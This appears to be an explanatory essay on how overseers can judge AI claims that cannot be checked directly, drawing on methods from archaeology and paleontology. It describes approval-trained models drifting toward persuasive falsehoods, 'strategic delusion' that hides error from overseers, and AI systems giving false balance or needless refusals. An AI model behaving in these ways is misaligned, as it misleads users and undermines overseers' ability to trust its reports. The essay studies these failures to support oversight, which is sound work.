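# Judging the truthfulness of AI claims when the truth cannot be checked directly

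## Claims that cannot be checked directly, and what an overseer must judge

Judging AI claims is part of AI oversight, the work of deciding whether an AI system's output is good enough to use or to reward. The overseer can be a person, an institution or another AI model. For many questions, the overseer can compare the output with ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the claim. For other questions, no ground truth is available. Nobody can look up how an extinct animal behaved, why people abandoned a settlement, or whether an untested AI system is safe. Archaeologists, paleontologists and geologists answer questions like these from the evidence that survives, and their methods may help an overseer judge an AI's answers.

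No one can observe Neanderthals, so claims about their daily life cannot be checked directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) asked ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5, now an old model) to describe a Neanderthal's day in one paragraph. The prompt also told ChatGPT that it was an expert on Neanderthal behavior. In one of the answers, "the men would head off to hunt large game" with spears and rocks, while the women and older children gathered plants and small animals. The sentence is presented as fact, with no hedge or source.

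Some archaeological evidence weighs against ChatGPT's sentence. Kuhn and Stiner, in *What's a mother to do?* (2006), argue that complementary roles for men and women appeared in Eurasia only with the Upper Paleolithic, which began there some 40,000 years ago or a little earlier. They suspect that Neanderthals of both sexes and all ages hunted together, according to Science News' *Stone Age Role Revolution*. The evidence from teeth is more mixed. *Division of labor by sex and age in Neandertals* (Estalrrich and Rosas, 2015) compared scratches and chips on the teeth of 19 individuals from sites in France, Belgium and Spain. Neanderthals used their front teeth as tools, and the scratches on the women's teeth were longer, which suggests that the sexes did some different jobs. The researchers could not tell which sex did which jobs, and Estalrrich thought it possible that both took an equal part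 in hunting big animals, as Archaeology's *Neanderthal Division of Labor* reports. This evidence doesn't refute ChatGPT's sentence, but it shows that the model presented one contested hypothesis among several as plain description.

Magnani and Clindaniel also measured which period of scholarship such texts most resemble. They generated 100 texts with the "expert" prompt and 100 without it, and compared them numerically with 2,063 abstracts of scholarly work on Neanderthals from 1923 to 2023. ChatGPT's texts came closest to the scholarship of the early 1960s. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish whether any single claim is true, because a text can be right or wrong whichever period it resembles.

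### Truth, belief and confidence

An overseer reading the hunting claim may want to know whether it is true, whether the AI believes it, and whether the AI's confidence in it is right. Truthfulness is saying what is true. Honesty is saying what one believes, even if it is false. An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true.

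Truth, calibration and honesty can vary separately. Suppose an AI makes 100 claims about extinct animals and sincerely gives each an 80% probability of being true, and 80 of them are true. The AI is honest and calibrated, yet 20 of its claims are false. A second AI makes the same claims but gives each a probability of 99%. If it is really that confident, it is as honest as the first AI, but its calibration is far worse. A third AI also gives each claim a probability of 80%, but it privately believes 30 of them are false and includes them because readers like them. It is calibrated, because its stated probabilities match the outcomes, but it is dishonest. If any of those 30 claims are true, it has stated truths it did not believe.

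The example also shows that calibration is a property of a set of claims, so no single claim can be well calibrated on its own, though it can be true or false. Measuring calibration requires knowing whether at least some of the claims in the set are true.

In work on AI, the distinction between truthfulness and honesty owes its standard form to Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They write the properties as implications that hold for every statement S:

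- Truthful: if the AI states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the AI states S, then the AI believes S.
- Undeluded: if the AI believes S, then S is true.

An AI that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not make an AI truthful, since its beliefs may be false. An AI that has no beliefs and states nothing meets all three conditions, so the definitions are useful only for a system that must also give answers.

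Evans and colleagues would base public standards on truthfulness before honesty. Honesty depends on what a system believes, but it is unclear what it means for some AI systems to believe anything, and a developer could deliberately build one whose beliefs nobody can read. Evans and colleagues also point out that a company can mislead its audience through an honest spokesperson who repeats what other staff know to be false, and that a network of AI systems could do the same. Truthfulness avoids these problems because the overseer checks the statement against the world and can ignore what goes on inside the system.

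For the Neanderthal claim, that advantage mostly disappears because the overseer cannot check the world either. Evans and colleagues partly allow for this by proposing a standard against "negligent falsehoods", since society often does not know what is false. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. The overseer then has to judge how probable a claim is on the evidence, which is much closer to an archaeologist's work than to looking up an answer.

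### Four reasons why nobody can check

A claim may be impossible to check directly because the event is past, as with the Neanderthal hunt. AI systems now make new claims of this kind as well as repeating old ones. OneStrata, an AI model from Nanjing University and Zhejiang Lab, arranges the world's fossil record on a single timeline. According to InternetUA's *Шість сотень мільйонів років під мікроскопом* (2026), the model used almost 2.85 million fossils and found that only two of the five great mass extinctions, those ending the Ordovician and the Permian, were large-scale collapses. The other three look weaker or more drawn out. In 金's *中国科学院院士沈树忠：AI赋能地层学解锁地球“档案”* (2026), Shen Shuzhong, the geologist who leads the team, said that the model's discoveries are not all necessarily correct and described them as leads for scientists to follow up.

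Checking every claim may take too long. If an AI summarised 100,000 excavation records, a specialist could check any one summary in ten minutes, but checking all of them would take about nine working years. Software developers can automatically run AI-written code to test whether it works. Kansa (2026) points out in *Archaeology in the AI Era* that such automatic checks may be hard to find outside software.

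Some claims can be checked only after people have had to act on them. An engineer may claim that a container will hold nuclear waste for 10,000 years, but the people deciding whether to bury it cannot wait to find out. The same problem arises, over a shorter period, when someone claims that an AI system will do no harm once thousands of companies rely on it.

The overseer may also lack the skill to judge a claim. Evans and colleagues give the example of a hunter-gatherer who has to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Search engine users face a milder version of this problem. Kansa reproduces AI-written search summaries on the age of the Great Sphinx at Giza. Microsoft's seemed to present two very different dates as equally plausible, and Google's called them "the subject of ongoing debate". Egyptologists date the monument to roughly 2500 BC and do not regard the far older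 date as a serious rival, but a casual reader cannot tell that from the summaries. The summaries showed too little confidence in a well-supported answer, which is the reverse of ChatGPT's error about the Neanderthals.

The remedy depends on why a claim cannot be checked directly. When checking every claim would take too much work, the overseer can check a random sample and estimate the error rate of the rest. An overseer who lacks the skill to check a claim can hire someone who has it, or use another AI as an assistant, but must then judge whether to trust that AI. When the answer will only be known later, the overseer can record the claim now and score it then, and so at least learn how far to trust the next one. There may be no remedy for a claim about a past event that left few traces. Several reasons can also apply at once. For example, a safety argument written by an AI may be too technical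 for its reviewer and concern a system that nobody has deployed yet.

### How training on approval can part from truth

The usual method of training AI systems gives some reason to expect that they will tend to get uncheckable claims wrong in a persuasive way. This tendency would make such claims a more serious problem.

A language model first learns to predict text. Kansa describes the result as a vast numeric representation of statistical patterns in writing, from which a chatbot selects each word partly at random. Developers then adjust the model with feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two or more answers to the same question and a judge marks the best one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judge's choices. They then gradually change the language model's internal numbers to make answers with high predicted approval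 more likely.

This process favors true answers over false ones only when the judge does. If an answer contains a wrong sum, a careful judge will mark it down, and training will make such errors rarer. But suppose a judge must choose between two answers about Neanderthal hunting and can check neither. One describes a vivid scene with spears and firelight, and the other briefly states that the evidence on sex roles is thin and disputed. The judge must rely on something else, perhaps fluency, detail, a confident tone (experimenters have tested whether real reviewers favor this), or agreement with what the judge already thought. If the vivid answer wins seven times in ten, the reward model learns that preference, and the language model shifts toward vivid scenes on similar questions, regardless of the facts.

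Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement that strategic selection has optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure toward truth. They deliberately leave belief out, so by their definition an AI can lie without intending to deceive. They also describe a further risk, "strategic delusion". If training rewards a false statement and also penalises the AI for saying what it does not believe, the AI can satisfy both demands by believing the falsehood, and an overseer who inspected its beliefs would find nothing wrong.

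In some subjects developers can replace the judge's opinion with a check, but no such check exists for questions like how Neanderthals spent their days. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of reasoning models (language models that write out intermediate steps before answering) in 28 disciplines. It describes specialised models whose training relies on mathematical solvers or chemical databases, including one that learned to plan chemical syntheses from chemically verifiable rewards.

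### Conclusions without observation

Researchers in historical sciences such as archaeology, paleontology and geology infer past events from what remains of them. Nobody saw birds evolve from dinosaurs, but paleontologists are about as sure of it as scientists are of anything. These inferences combine a trace (a present-day remnant, such as a fossil or a tool mark) with a background assumption (a general claim that links the trace to a conclusion).

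Research on *Spinosaurus*, a giant predatory dinosaur, shows both the method and its limits. *Limb proportions predict aquatic habits and soft-tissue flippers in extinct amniotes* (2025) used machine learning to infer how much time extinct animals spent in water. The researchers collected 11,410 measurements from 747 living and fossil specimens and trained models on species whose habits they already knew, according to Antipov (2026), in *Машинное обучение снова отправило спинозавра жить под воду*. The trace is a set of limb bones, and the background assumption is that limb proportions and habits were related in extinct animals as they are in the species with known habits. The best models identified flippers and strong adaptation to water with more than 90% accuracy, and they placed *Spinosaurus* among the highly aquatic animals. That accuracy was measured on animals with known habits, and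 nobody can check the classification of *Spinosaurus* in the same way. Its dense bones also fit a life spent often underwater, but a digital model of its body suggests that it was too buoyant and too slow in deep water to chase prey and fished from the shallows. Antipov judges that the limb study strengthens the aquatic view but does not settle the dispute.

The Bayes factor measures how strongly a trace supports a claim. It is the probability of the trace if the claim is true divided by the probability of the trace if the claim is false. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying the odds before seeing the trace by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards.

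Take the claim that Neanderthal men and women did partly different work, and start from even odds, 1 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a difference in tooth grooves like the one in the 19 individuals had a 60% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false:

Bayes factor = 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3  
New odds = 1 × 3 = 3, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%

The same grooves are much weaker evidence for ChatGPT's claim that the men did the big-game hunting. Longer grooves could come from working hides or preparing food, no matter who hunted, so they may be nearly as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. In that case the Bayes factor is close to 1 and barely changes the odds that the claim is true, whereas a factor below 1 would lower them.

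Applying these methods to AI relies on an analogy that is weak in one respect. An AI's account of a fossil, unlike the fossil itself, may depend on what paleontologists find convincing, because approval helped to shape the system that wrote it. The account can also leave out traces that would contradict it. Human scholars select their evidence too, but rivals in the same field know the material and have an interest in pointing out what is missing.

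Direct tests are also scarce. Ferdinan and colleagues found no dedicated reasoning models for archaeology and history. They rated the resources for evaluating such models on a scale from 0 to 3, and the social sciences and humanities averaged 1.6, against 2.32 for the physical sciences and engineering. They counted published models and benchmarks and did not test anyone's reasoning, so the gap reflects how little researchers have built and measured. General-purpose models might reason about the past well or badly. A result they cite from medicine is a reason not to assume that these models reason well. A reasoning model reached 95% accuracy in diagnosis, but 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. The evaluators in that case could compare the reasoning with correct diagnoses, while an archaeologist reading an AI's argument about Neanderthal hunting can test it only against whatever traces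 survive.

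## Deciding whether surviving evidence can answer the question

Before weighing an AI's claim about the past, an overseer should ask what traces the event would have left and whether any could have survived. For some questions, no useful trace could have survived, so nobody can know the answer from the remaining evidence. A detailed answer to such a question is a guess, however well the AI argues for it. Philosophers of science disagree about how common these questions are, and their debate has produced some practical ways of recognising them.

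### Why the past leaves so much evidence

Experimenters test a general claim by repeatedly creating the same conditions, but geologists cannot rerun an extinction. According to *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland, 2002), they instead propose competing hypotheses and search for a "smoking gun", a trace showing that one of the hypotheses currently available best explains the traces found so far. The conclusion is provisional, because somebody may later think of a better hypothesis or find a trace that doesn't fit.

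The reason to expect smoking guns is what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, glass lands on both sides of the frame and the ball ends up on the bedroom floor. Anyone who later finds the ball and a few shards can work out what happened, and a different few shards would have been enough too. The effects overdetermine the cause, meaning that many separate small sets of effects are each enough to reveal it. Causes rarely determine their effects in this way. A short circuit burns a house down only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out, so a person who knows only about the short circuit can't tell whether the house will burn.

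The asymmetry is a reason to look for evidence of a past event, but it doesn't guarantee that we will find conclusive evidence. Lewis's thesis requires only that the traces exist, and they may be too small or too scattered for anyone to read. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, also allows that a small set of traces may make a past event only highly probable. Nor does the asymmetry help with predictions, such as the claim that an AI system will do no harm after its release. A little ash shows that a volcano erupted, but forecasting an eruption is much harder.

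### The end-Cretaceous extinction

Before 1980, researchers had blamed the extinction of the dinosaurs on disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid, among other causes. That year Luis and Walter Alvarez reported unusually large amounts of the metal iridium in the thin layer of rock that marks the end of the Cretaceous period. By Cleland's figures, the layer contained about 10 parts per billion, against a normal level of about 0.3. Iridium is more abundant in asteroids and in the Earth's mantle than in its crust, so the find favored an impact or volcanoes over the other explanations, but did little to decide between those two.

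Shocked quartz, meaning quartz grains with internal damage from extreme pressure, decided between them. Geologists reported extensive deposits of it in the same layer in 1984, and by 1988 they had established that volcanoes do not produce it. It occurs on Earth only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions.

Bayes factors show the difference between the two finds, here comparing an impact with volcanoes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an impact had a 50% chance of leaving the iridium and volcanoes had a 40% chance:

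Iridium: 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25  
Shocked quartz: 0.50 ÷ 0.005 = 100

The second line assumes a 50% chance of shocked quartz after an impact and a 0.5% chance after eruptions. Starting from even odds, the iridium alone raises the probability of an impact to only about 56%, while the quartz alone raises it to about 99%. But the quartz only helps decide between an impact and volcanoes. As Cleland notes, it is irrelevant to whether a disease killed the dinosaurs.

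Most geologists accepted the asteroid impact before anyone had identified its crater. They agreed that failing to find it would be only weak evidence against the impact, since the Earth's active geology might have destroyed the crater, especially if the asteroid had landed in deep ocean. The same reasoning applies when an AI argues from missing evidence. A missing trace counts against a claim only to the extent that, if the claim were true, the trace would probably have survived and been found. The crater later turned up at Chicxulub on Mexico's Yucatán peninsula, and *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* (2026) dates it to about 66 million years ago.

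Evidence of an impact does not by itself show that the impact caused the extinction, and paleontologists took longer to accept that it did. They could not tell from their fossils whether the deaths occurred within a few years or over 10,000 or even 500,000 years. Peter Ward's work on ammonites, shelled relatives of squid with a far richer fossil record than dinosaurs, helped to persuade them in 1990 that the extinction was fast and global. An overseer who is told that "an asteroid killed the dinosaurs" should therefore ask for evidence both that an asteroid hit and that it caused the extinction.

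How hard a question sounds is a poor guide to whether surviving evidence can answer it. Researchers are still working on how much of the end-Cretaceous extinction the impact explains. *Timing and causes of forest fire at the K–Pg boundary* (2022) describes a consensus that the impact was "at least partially responsible", and Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, lowered the estimate of sulfur's role. The season of the impact sounds much harder to determine, but *The Mesozoic terminated in boreal spring* (2022) used the bone structure and chemistry of fish that died that day to show that it was spring in the northern hemisphere.

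### Lost information and the case against pessimism

Processes that leave traces also destroy them. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so you can't tell from its final position where it started. Fossilization can erase differences in the same way, so that the surviving evidence doesn't favor any of the rival hypotheses.

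Turner calls such a tie "local underdetermination" and sets four conditions for it:

- The two hypotheses are genuine rivals and cannot both be true.
- All the evidence now available supports them equally.
- They are about equally simple and explain about equally much.
- Background theories give some reason to think that no future evidence will separate them.

The last condition distinguishes a lasting tie from an ordinary unsolved problem. Turner's clearest example is the exact number of tyrannosaurs alive just before the asteroid struck. Only a tiny fraction of any species fossilizes, so the fossil record does not contain the number.

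Currie (2019), in *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, rejects both premises of a more general pessimism, which holds that most claims about the past lack support because all evidence about the past comes from traces and traces are usually too poor. Besides traces, researchers draw on simulations, links between past events (an idea Currie developed partly with Kim Sterelny), and comparisons with separate cases. For example, kiwis rely on smell and touch more than sight, as do nocturnal rodents, which evolved these habits independently. The resemblance is evidence that life on a dark forest floor favors such senses.

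Currie also thinks it is a mistake to bet that traces will stay unreadable, because nobody can predict which remains will matter, and because archaeologists and paleontologists are "methodological omnivores" who adapt any technique that works. *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (Currie, 2018) gives the example of paleontologists who described a new species of extinct platypus from a single tooth. Like the philosopher Alison Wylie, Currie stresses that many partial strands of evidence can together support a conclusion.

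This optimism depends on the case. Currie is willing to say we know that Polynesian settlers were mainly to blame for the extinction of the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds. The moa died out only about 600 years ago, on islands where any new species must have come with people. The giant mammals of North America disappeared much earlier, while the climate was changing and wolves were arriving along with humans, so it is far harder to tell how much humans were to blame. Currie suspects that the hypothesis is false when it blames humans worldwide, but expects researchers to learn a lot by pursuing it. An AI can likewise give the wrong answer to a question that it correctly judges to be answerable.

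### Dinosaur color as a test

In 2005 and 2007, Turner used dinosaur color as a prime example of local underdetermination and predicted that we would probably never know what color dinosaurs were. This was a reasonable view. *Elaborate plumage patterning in a Cretaceous bird* (2018) states that people long thought color in fossil vertebrates "essentially unknowable" because pigments seemed not to survive.

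At about the same time, Jakob Vinther, a graduate student at Yale, was examining fossil squid ink under a microscope when he noticed tiny balls that looked just like those in fresh ink (Lius, *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*). He suspected that they were melanosomes, the cell structures that hold the pigment melanin. In 2008 Vinther and his colleagues reported that a fossil feather roughly 100 million years old had melanosomes in its black bands and none in its white ones.

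The first dinosaur colors followed in 2010. In living birds, sausage-shaped melanosomes mostly hold black pigment and round ones mostly hold a reddish pigment. Vinther's team compared melanosomes from 29 feathers of *Anchiornis*, a small dinosaur, with those of living birds and inferred that it had a gray body, black-and-white wings and a reddish-brown crest. Within days of that paper, another team inferred that *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Turner conceded the bet. Scientists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, but nobody had thought to look in them for melanosomes.

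Some paleontologists doubted that the structures were melanosomes. Mary Schweitzer thought they were bacteria, and *Morphological and Geochemical Evidence of Eumelanin Preservation in the Feathers* (2011) warned that bacteria could mimic every feature used to identify melanosomes. Vinther replied that bacteria would be all over the animal, whereas these structures appeared only where pigment would be expected. Chemical tests reported in *Molecular composition and ultrastructure of Jurassic paravian feathers* (2015) later detected remains of the black pigment itself in *Anchiornis*. Schweitzer now accepts that melanosomes can survive, but not that their shape reveals an animal's color.

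That second objection is stronger. Heat and pressure change the shape of melanosomes, and *Taphonomic experiments reveal authentic molecular signals for fossil melanins* (Slater, Ito and colleagues, 2023) reports that reconstructions from shape alone are only 61.9% accurate. The paleontologist Maria McNamara told Lius that other sciences demand 95% confidence. The comparison is loose, because the usual 95% standard limits how often chance alone would produce a positive result and does not measure how often a method names the right color. A method that is right 62% of the time still provides evidence, and its conclusions should be stated with about that much confidence. Vinther says the method is more accurate for black and reddish-brown than for gray, which it confuses with some blues.

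Chemistry may be better evidence of pigment than the shape of melanosomes. Slater and colleagues heated modern feathers to learn which chemical remains of pigment are genuine, and then found evidence of the reddish pigment in a feathered dinosaur, an early bird and fossil frogs. Chemistry can also contradict shape. *Chemical characterization of pterosaur melanin challenges color inferences in extinct animals* (2019) describes a flying reptile whose melanosomes looked like the reddish kind but contained the black pigment.

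The method is weakest for skin. In 2025 Gallagher and colleagues reported color patterning in the skin of young sauropods, which were long-necked dinosaurs, and the art released with the paper showed them as brown. In *The colour of sauropod skin*, Rossi and McNamara (2026) accept that some of the structures are melanosomes but reject the conclusion about color. The 2025 study measured only 16 or 32 melanosomes per sample, when the norm is at least 50, and some were partly buried in rock. More seriously, it applied data from feathers to skin, where earlier work had found no link between melanosome shape and color. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support any conclusion about the color of sauropod skin, although it does support some conclusions about feathers.

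### Sorting questions into three groups

Turner lost the bet but does not conclude that scientists should stop making such predictions, since they have to choose which problems to work on. Turner separates a bet that current methods will not answer a question from a bet that no future method will. Before 2008 the first bet on dinosaur color was safe, and only the second was rash. This distinction, together with the search for smoking guns, suggests a rule for sorting questions:

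- **Decidable now:** the rival answers predict different traces, and researchers have found and can read traces that favor one of them.
- **Undecided but open:** the rivals predict different traces, but nobody has yet found them or learned to read them.
- **Probably out of reach:** what we know about how traces form and decay gives a specific reason to think that nothing able to separate the rivals survives.

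An overseer should sort narrow questions, because a single topic can include questions from all three groups. Whether an asteroid struck is decidable. Whether it would have caused the extinction without the volcanic eruptions then under way in India is open, and the exact number of tyrannosaurs it killed is probably out of reach. The works behind this rule do not discuss AI, so what follows about AI answers is inference.

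When surviving evidence can settle a question, an honest AI answers with high confidence and names the evidence that rules out the main rival answer. The likely failure is false balance, as in the search summaries that presented the age of the Great Sphinx as an open debate. A more extreme version is needless refusal, such as saying that nobody can know the color of any dinosaur, a view that has been out of date since 2010.

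An honest answer to an open question includes the plausible hypotheses, how probable each is, and what evidence would decide between them. An AI is likely to pick one hypothesis and present it as fact, as ChatGPT did with Neanderthal hunting. It may also treat a disputed result as settled, such as by saying that sauropods were brown.

When the surviving evidence probably can't answer a question, an honest AI says so and explains what destroyed the rest. It can still offer a less precise answer, such as a rough range for the number of tyrannosaurs based on how densely large predators live today. An AI that fails here will probably do so by inventing a more precise answer than the evidence supports.

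Refusals need checking too, because "nobody can know" is itself a claim about the evidence. The overseer can ask which traces would have settled the question and why none could survive. There is a good answer for the tyrannosaurs, but an AI that refuses out of habit may not have one. Turner points out that scientists who agree a question is hopeless will stop working on it, so it stays unanswered. Unfounded refusals from AI systems that many researchers consult could have the same effect.

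The overseer may also misclassify a question. In 2005 it would have been reasonable to classify dinosaur color as unanswerable from surviving evidence and to reject any AI's answer. That would have been fair if the AI had only asserted that *Anchiornis* had a red crest, but a mistake if it had proposed looking for melanosomes in the animal's feathers. An AI that claims to answer a question classified as unanswerable should therefore have to name a new trace or a new way to interpret a known one. The overseer can often test the method on animals whose traits are known, as researchers did when studying *Spinosaurus*.

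## Taking a claim apart into evidence, assumptions and conclusion

Even when surviving evidence can answer a question, the overseer still has to check whether a particular answer follows from it. In the 1820s the geologist William Buckland found a skeleton in Paviland Cave in Wales, covered in red ochre and surrounded by worked ivory. Buckland concluded from the ivory that the skeleton was a woman's, and people soon told stories that she had been a witch or a follower of a Roman army camp. By 1913 researchers had established that the "Red Lady" was a man, and dating in the 1960s placed him in the Upper Paleolithic, tens of thousands of years before the Romans. Buckland had the same bones as the later researchers, but he assumed that such ornaments belonged to a woman, and the biblical chronology of the day was too short to include the right date.

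The archaeologist Robert Chapman and the philosopher Alison Wylie use this case to show that a trace supports a conclusion only when combined with background assumptions. Their book *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology* (2016) describes these assumptions as provisional scaffolding, which researchers rely on while they test and replace parts of it. An overseer can use their analysis to find the parts of an AI's argument that somebody can check.

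### The parts of an argument

Chapman and Wylie adapt a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. It has six parts, shown here with an argument about copper ingots found in Sardinia:

- Datum: the trace from which the argument starts. The lead in the ingots has the same mix of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in mass) as the lead in copper ore from Apliki, in Cyprus.
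- Claim: the conclusion. The copper came from Apliki.
- Warrant: the background assumption that links the datum to the claim. Copper keeps the lead isotope ratios of its ore, and different ore deposits have different ratios.
- Backing: the reasons for accepting the warrant, such as the physics of radioactive decay and analyses of ore from many mines.
- Qualifier: the strength of the claim, such as "probably" or "almost certainly".
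- Rebuttal: a circumstance that would defeat the argument. Smiths might have melted together copper from several mines.

Toulmin's rebuttals apply to the warrant. Chapman and Wylie also allow rebuttals of the datum, such as the objection that a measurement was faulty. They also count facts about a particular subject as warrants, and a reader who knows only the general rules of logic may be unable to judge these. For example, a reader needs to know about metals to judge whether smelting changes lead isotope ratios.

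In *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology*, a review of the book, Leonelli objects that the scheme treats the physical object as the datum. Archaeologists often reason from drawings, photographs and measurements long after an excavation has ended. The objection applies to the copper ingots because the argument starts from ratios that a laboratory measured, not from the ingots. An overseer should therefore record the measurement as the datum and ask separately how the laboratory obtained it.

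### Where the Sardinian ingots came from

In the late Bronze Age, traders shipped copper around the Mediterranean as "oxhide" ingots, slabs shaped roughly like a stretched hide. A laboratory in Oxford argued from lead isotopes that the ingots found in Sardinia came from Cyprus, some 2,000 kilometers away. That would be surprising, because Sardinia had copper ore of its own. Chapman and Wylie diagram the case as an argument "constrained by multiple rebuttals".

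The method works because copper ore contains a little lead. Three of lead's four stable isotopes build up as uranium and thorium decay, so their proportions depend on the age and history of the ore. Budd, Pollard and colleagues (1995) reported a widespread impression that "something is amiss" in the field in *Lead Isotope Analysis and Oxhide Ingots*, although they thought the method was extremely important for tracing metals. Knapp (2000) collected the objections in *Archaeology, Science-Based Archaeology and the Mediterranean Bronze Age Metals Trade*, and Gale (2001) replied for the Oxford laboratory under the same title.

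**Are the measurements right?** Knapp noted that some older isotope measurements had proved imprecise. According to Gale, Knapp also argued that the ingots had separate origins because the Sardinian ones contained arsenic and the Cypriot ones apparently did not. Gale replied that when both were measured with the same calibrated method, arsenic averaged 0.46% in the Sardinian ingots and 0.45% in the Cypriot ones.

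Knapp and Gale disagreed about whether isotopes can distinguish Sardinian ores from Cypriot ones. Knapp argued that Sardinian ores vary so much that they obscure the Cypriot pattern. Gale attributed this variation to combining lead deposits with copper deposits, and ancient rocks with much younger ones. Gale found no overlap between the relevant ores of the two islands.

Gale partly conceded that the copper could have come from an ore that nobody has sampled. Ingots from before about 1250 BC, including those from the Uluburun shipwreck, matched no known source, which Gale took to mean that researchers had yet to sample the right deposits. Gale therefore claimed an Apliki origin only for later ingots, but even these could have come from an unsampled deposit with the same ratios.

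**Did smelting add other lead?** Knapp pointed out that the fuel, or the minerals added to help the ore melt, could contain lead. Enough of this lead would usually have shifted the ingots' isotope ratios away from those of the ore, so their close match with Apliki makes significant contamination less likely.

The most serious objection was that smiths may have mixed copper from several sources. Fifty ingots from around the Mediterranean varied by only 0.5% on a standard isotope plot, which seems to point to a single mine. Knapp replied that repeatedly mixing copper from many mines would also produce a tight cluster, centered on the average of those mines, and that isotopes could not distinguish the two explanations.

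Gale used the arithmetic of mixing to distinguish them. Suppose smiths combine ores A and B, and a fraction *f* of the lead-206 in the mixture comes from A. Any ratio with lead-206 as its denominator then follows the same rule:

Ratio in mixture = *f* × ratio in A + (1 − *f*) × ratio in B

On a plot of two such ratios, every mixture of A and B therefore lies on the straight line between them. Gale drew these lines for the Cypriot ores. No mixture reproduced most of the Apliki range, and mixtures could approach the lowest-lying Apliki ores only if they included ore from the Kalavassos region. No Cypriot artifact suggests that anyone used Kalavassos ore in ancient times. Ingots made from varying mixtures would also have been spread out along the lines.

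Gale also argued against the idea that smiths made ingots from scrap. Much of the scrap would have been bronze, which contains tin, but the ingots contain only traces of it. Gale acknowledged that nobody had directly tested how well Bronze Age refining could remove large amounts of tin. There was also evidence from the Cape Gelidonya shipwreck, where the finished metal objects had widely varying isotope ratios but the ingots had nearly uniform ones. If mixing had made the ingots uniform, it should have made the objects more uniform too.

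Knapp's remaining objection was that very few finished artifacts match the ingots. This counts against a different claim, that people used the ingots to make most of their tools and weapons. Gale suggested that Apliki copper might have been mainly exported, while Cypriots made their own tools with copper from other mines.

Some caution is warranted because Gale was defending the laboratory's own data, but the replies address the objections with measurements. Gale also reports that the group around Budd had grudgingly come to regard Apliki as the likely source. The evidence supports "probably from the Apliki area" for ingots made after about 1250 BC and a weaker conclusion for earlier ones.

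### Chains and cables

The isotope argument is a chain of five steps: the measurements are accurate, the ores are distinguishable, no unsampled ore looks the same, smelting added no significant foreign lead, and the smiths did not mix their copper. If any step fails, the argument fails. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of being right, assuming that the earlier steps are right. The chance that all five are right is

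0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or about 59%.

With ten such steps, the chance would fall to about 35%. For a five-step argument to have a 90% chance of success, each step would need to be about 98% certain. An argument is usually less certain than its least certain step, because the other steps can fail too. These figures give the chance that the argument works, but the conclusion can be more probable than that. The copper might have come from Apliki even if one of the measurements was wrong.

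Wylie contrasts a chain with a cable, which has many strands and can hold when one breaks. The image goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Another review of the book, Currie's *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology* (2017), makes the same contrast in the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's terms. "Tall, skinny" arguments collapse when they lose a premise, while "short, stocky, and tangled" ones survive. Gale cites traces of gold and silver in the ingots as another strand of evidence for a Cypriot source, though Knapp denies that they can establish one. How much a strand adds depends on whether it shares assumptions with the others, which the next section covers.

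An AI's report can depend on a long chain of steps even when it reads as one smooth explanation. Kansa cites a Microsoft Research study in which the errors of even the newest language models compounded over long, complex tasks. An overseer who asks only whether each step sounds plausible could accept ten steps that are each 90% likely to be right, even though the whole argument probably fails.

### Checking an AI report part by part

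The following procedure applies the analysis in Chapman and Wylie's book on archaeology to AI. How well the procedure works on AI reports remains to be tested.

1. List every trace on which the report relies.
2. Confirm that each trace exists, and that the source says what the report claims.
3. Write down the assumptions that connect the traces to the conclusion, including those the report leaves out.
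4. Look for the backing of each assumption and for circumstances in which it would fail.
5. Mark which parts somebody can check, and compare the result with the report's stated confidence.

Applied to an AI report on the Sardinian ingots, the last step might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Kind | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| The ingots have certain isotope ratios | Trace | Read the published measurements or analyze the ingots again |
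| Apliki ore has the same ratios | Trace | Read the published analyses or take new samples |
| Smelting adds little foreign lead | Assumption | Analyze the fuels and minerals that smelters could have used |
| No other ore has the same ratios | Assumption | Sample more deposits, which can never rule this out completely |
| Smiths did not mix copper from several mines | Assumption | Draw mixing lines and measure the tin |
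| The copper came from Apliki | Conclusion | No direct check |

People can check most of what the conclusion depends on, even though nobody can watch the Bronze Age smelters at work. Someone who knows little about archaeology can compare a quotation with its source, but judging an assumption about smelting usually takes a specialist. The list therefore also shows the overseer which kind of expert to ask.

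When a report cites too many traces to check, the overseer can again check a random sample. The overseer can then allow for the error rate in later analyses, as Kansa advises for data that AI has extracted from archaeological reports. If 5 of 50 randomly chosen citations are wrong, the best estimate for the whole report is 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The overseer should still check every trace that would defeat the conclusion if it were false.

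### Invented sources and misused ones

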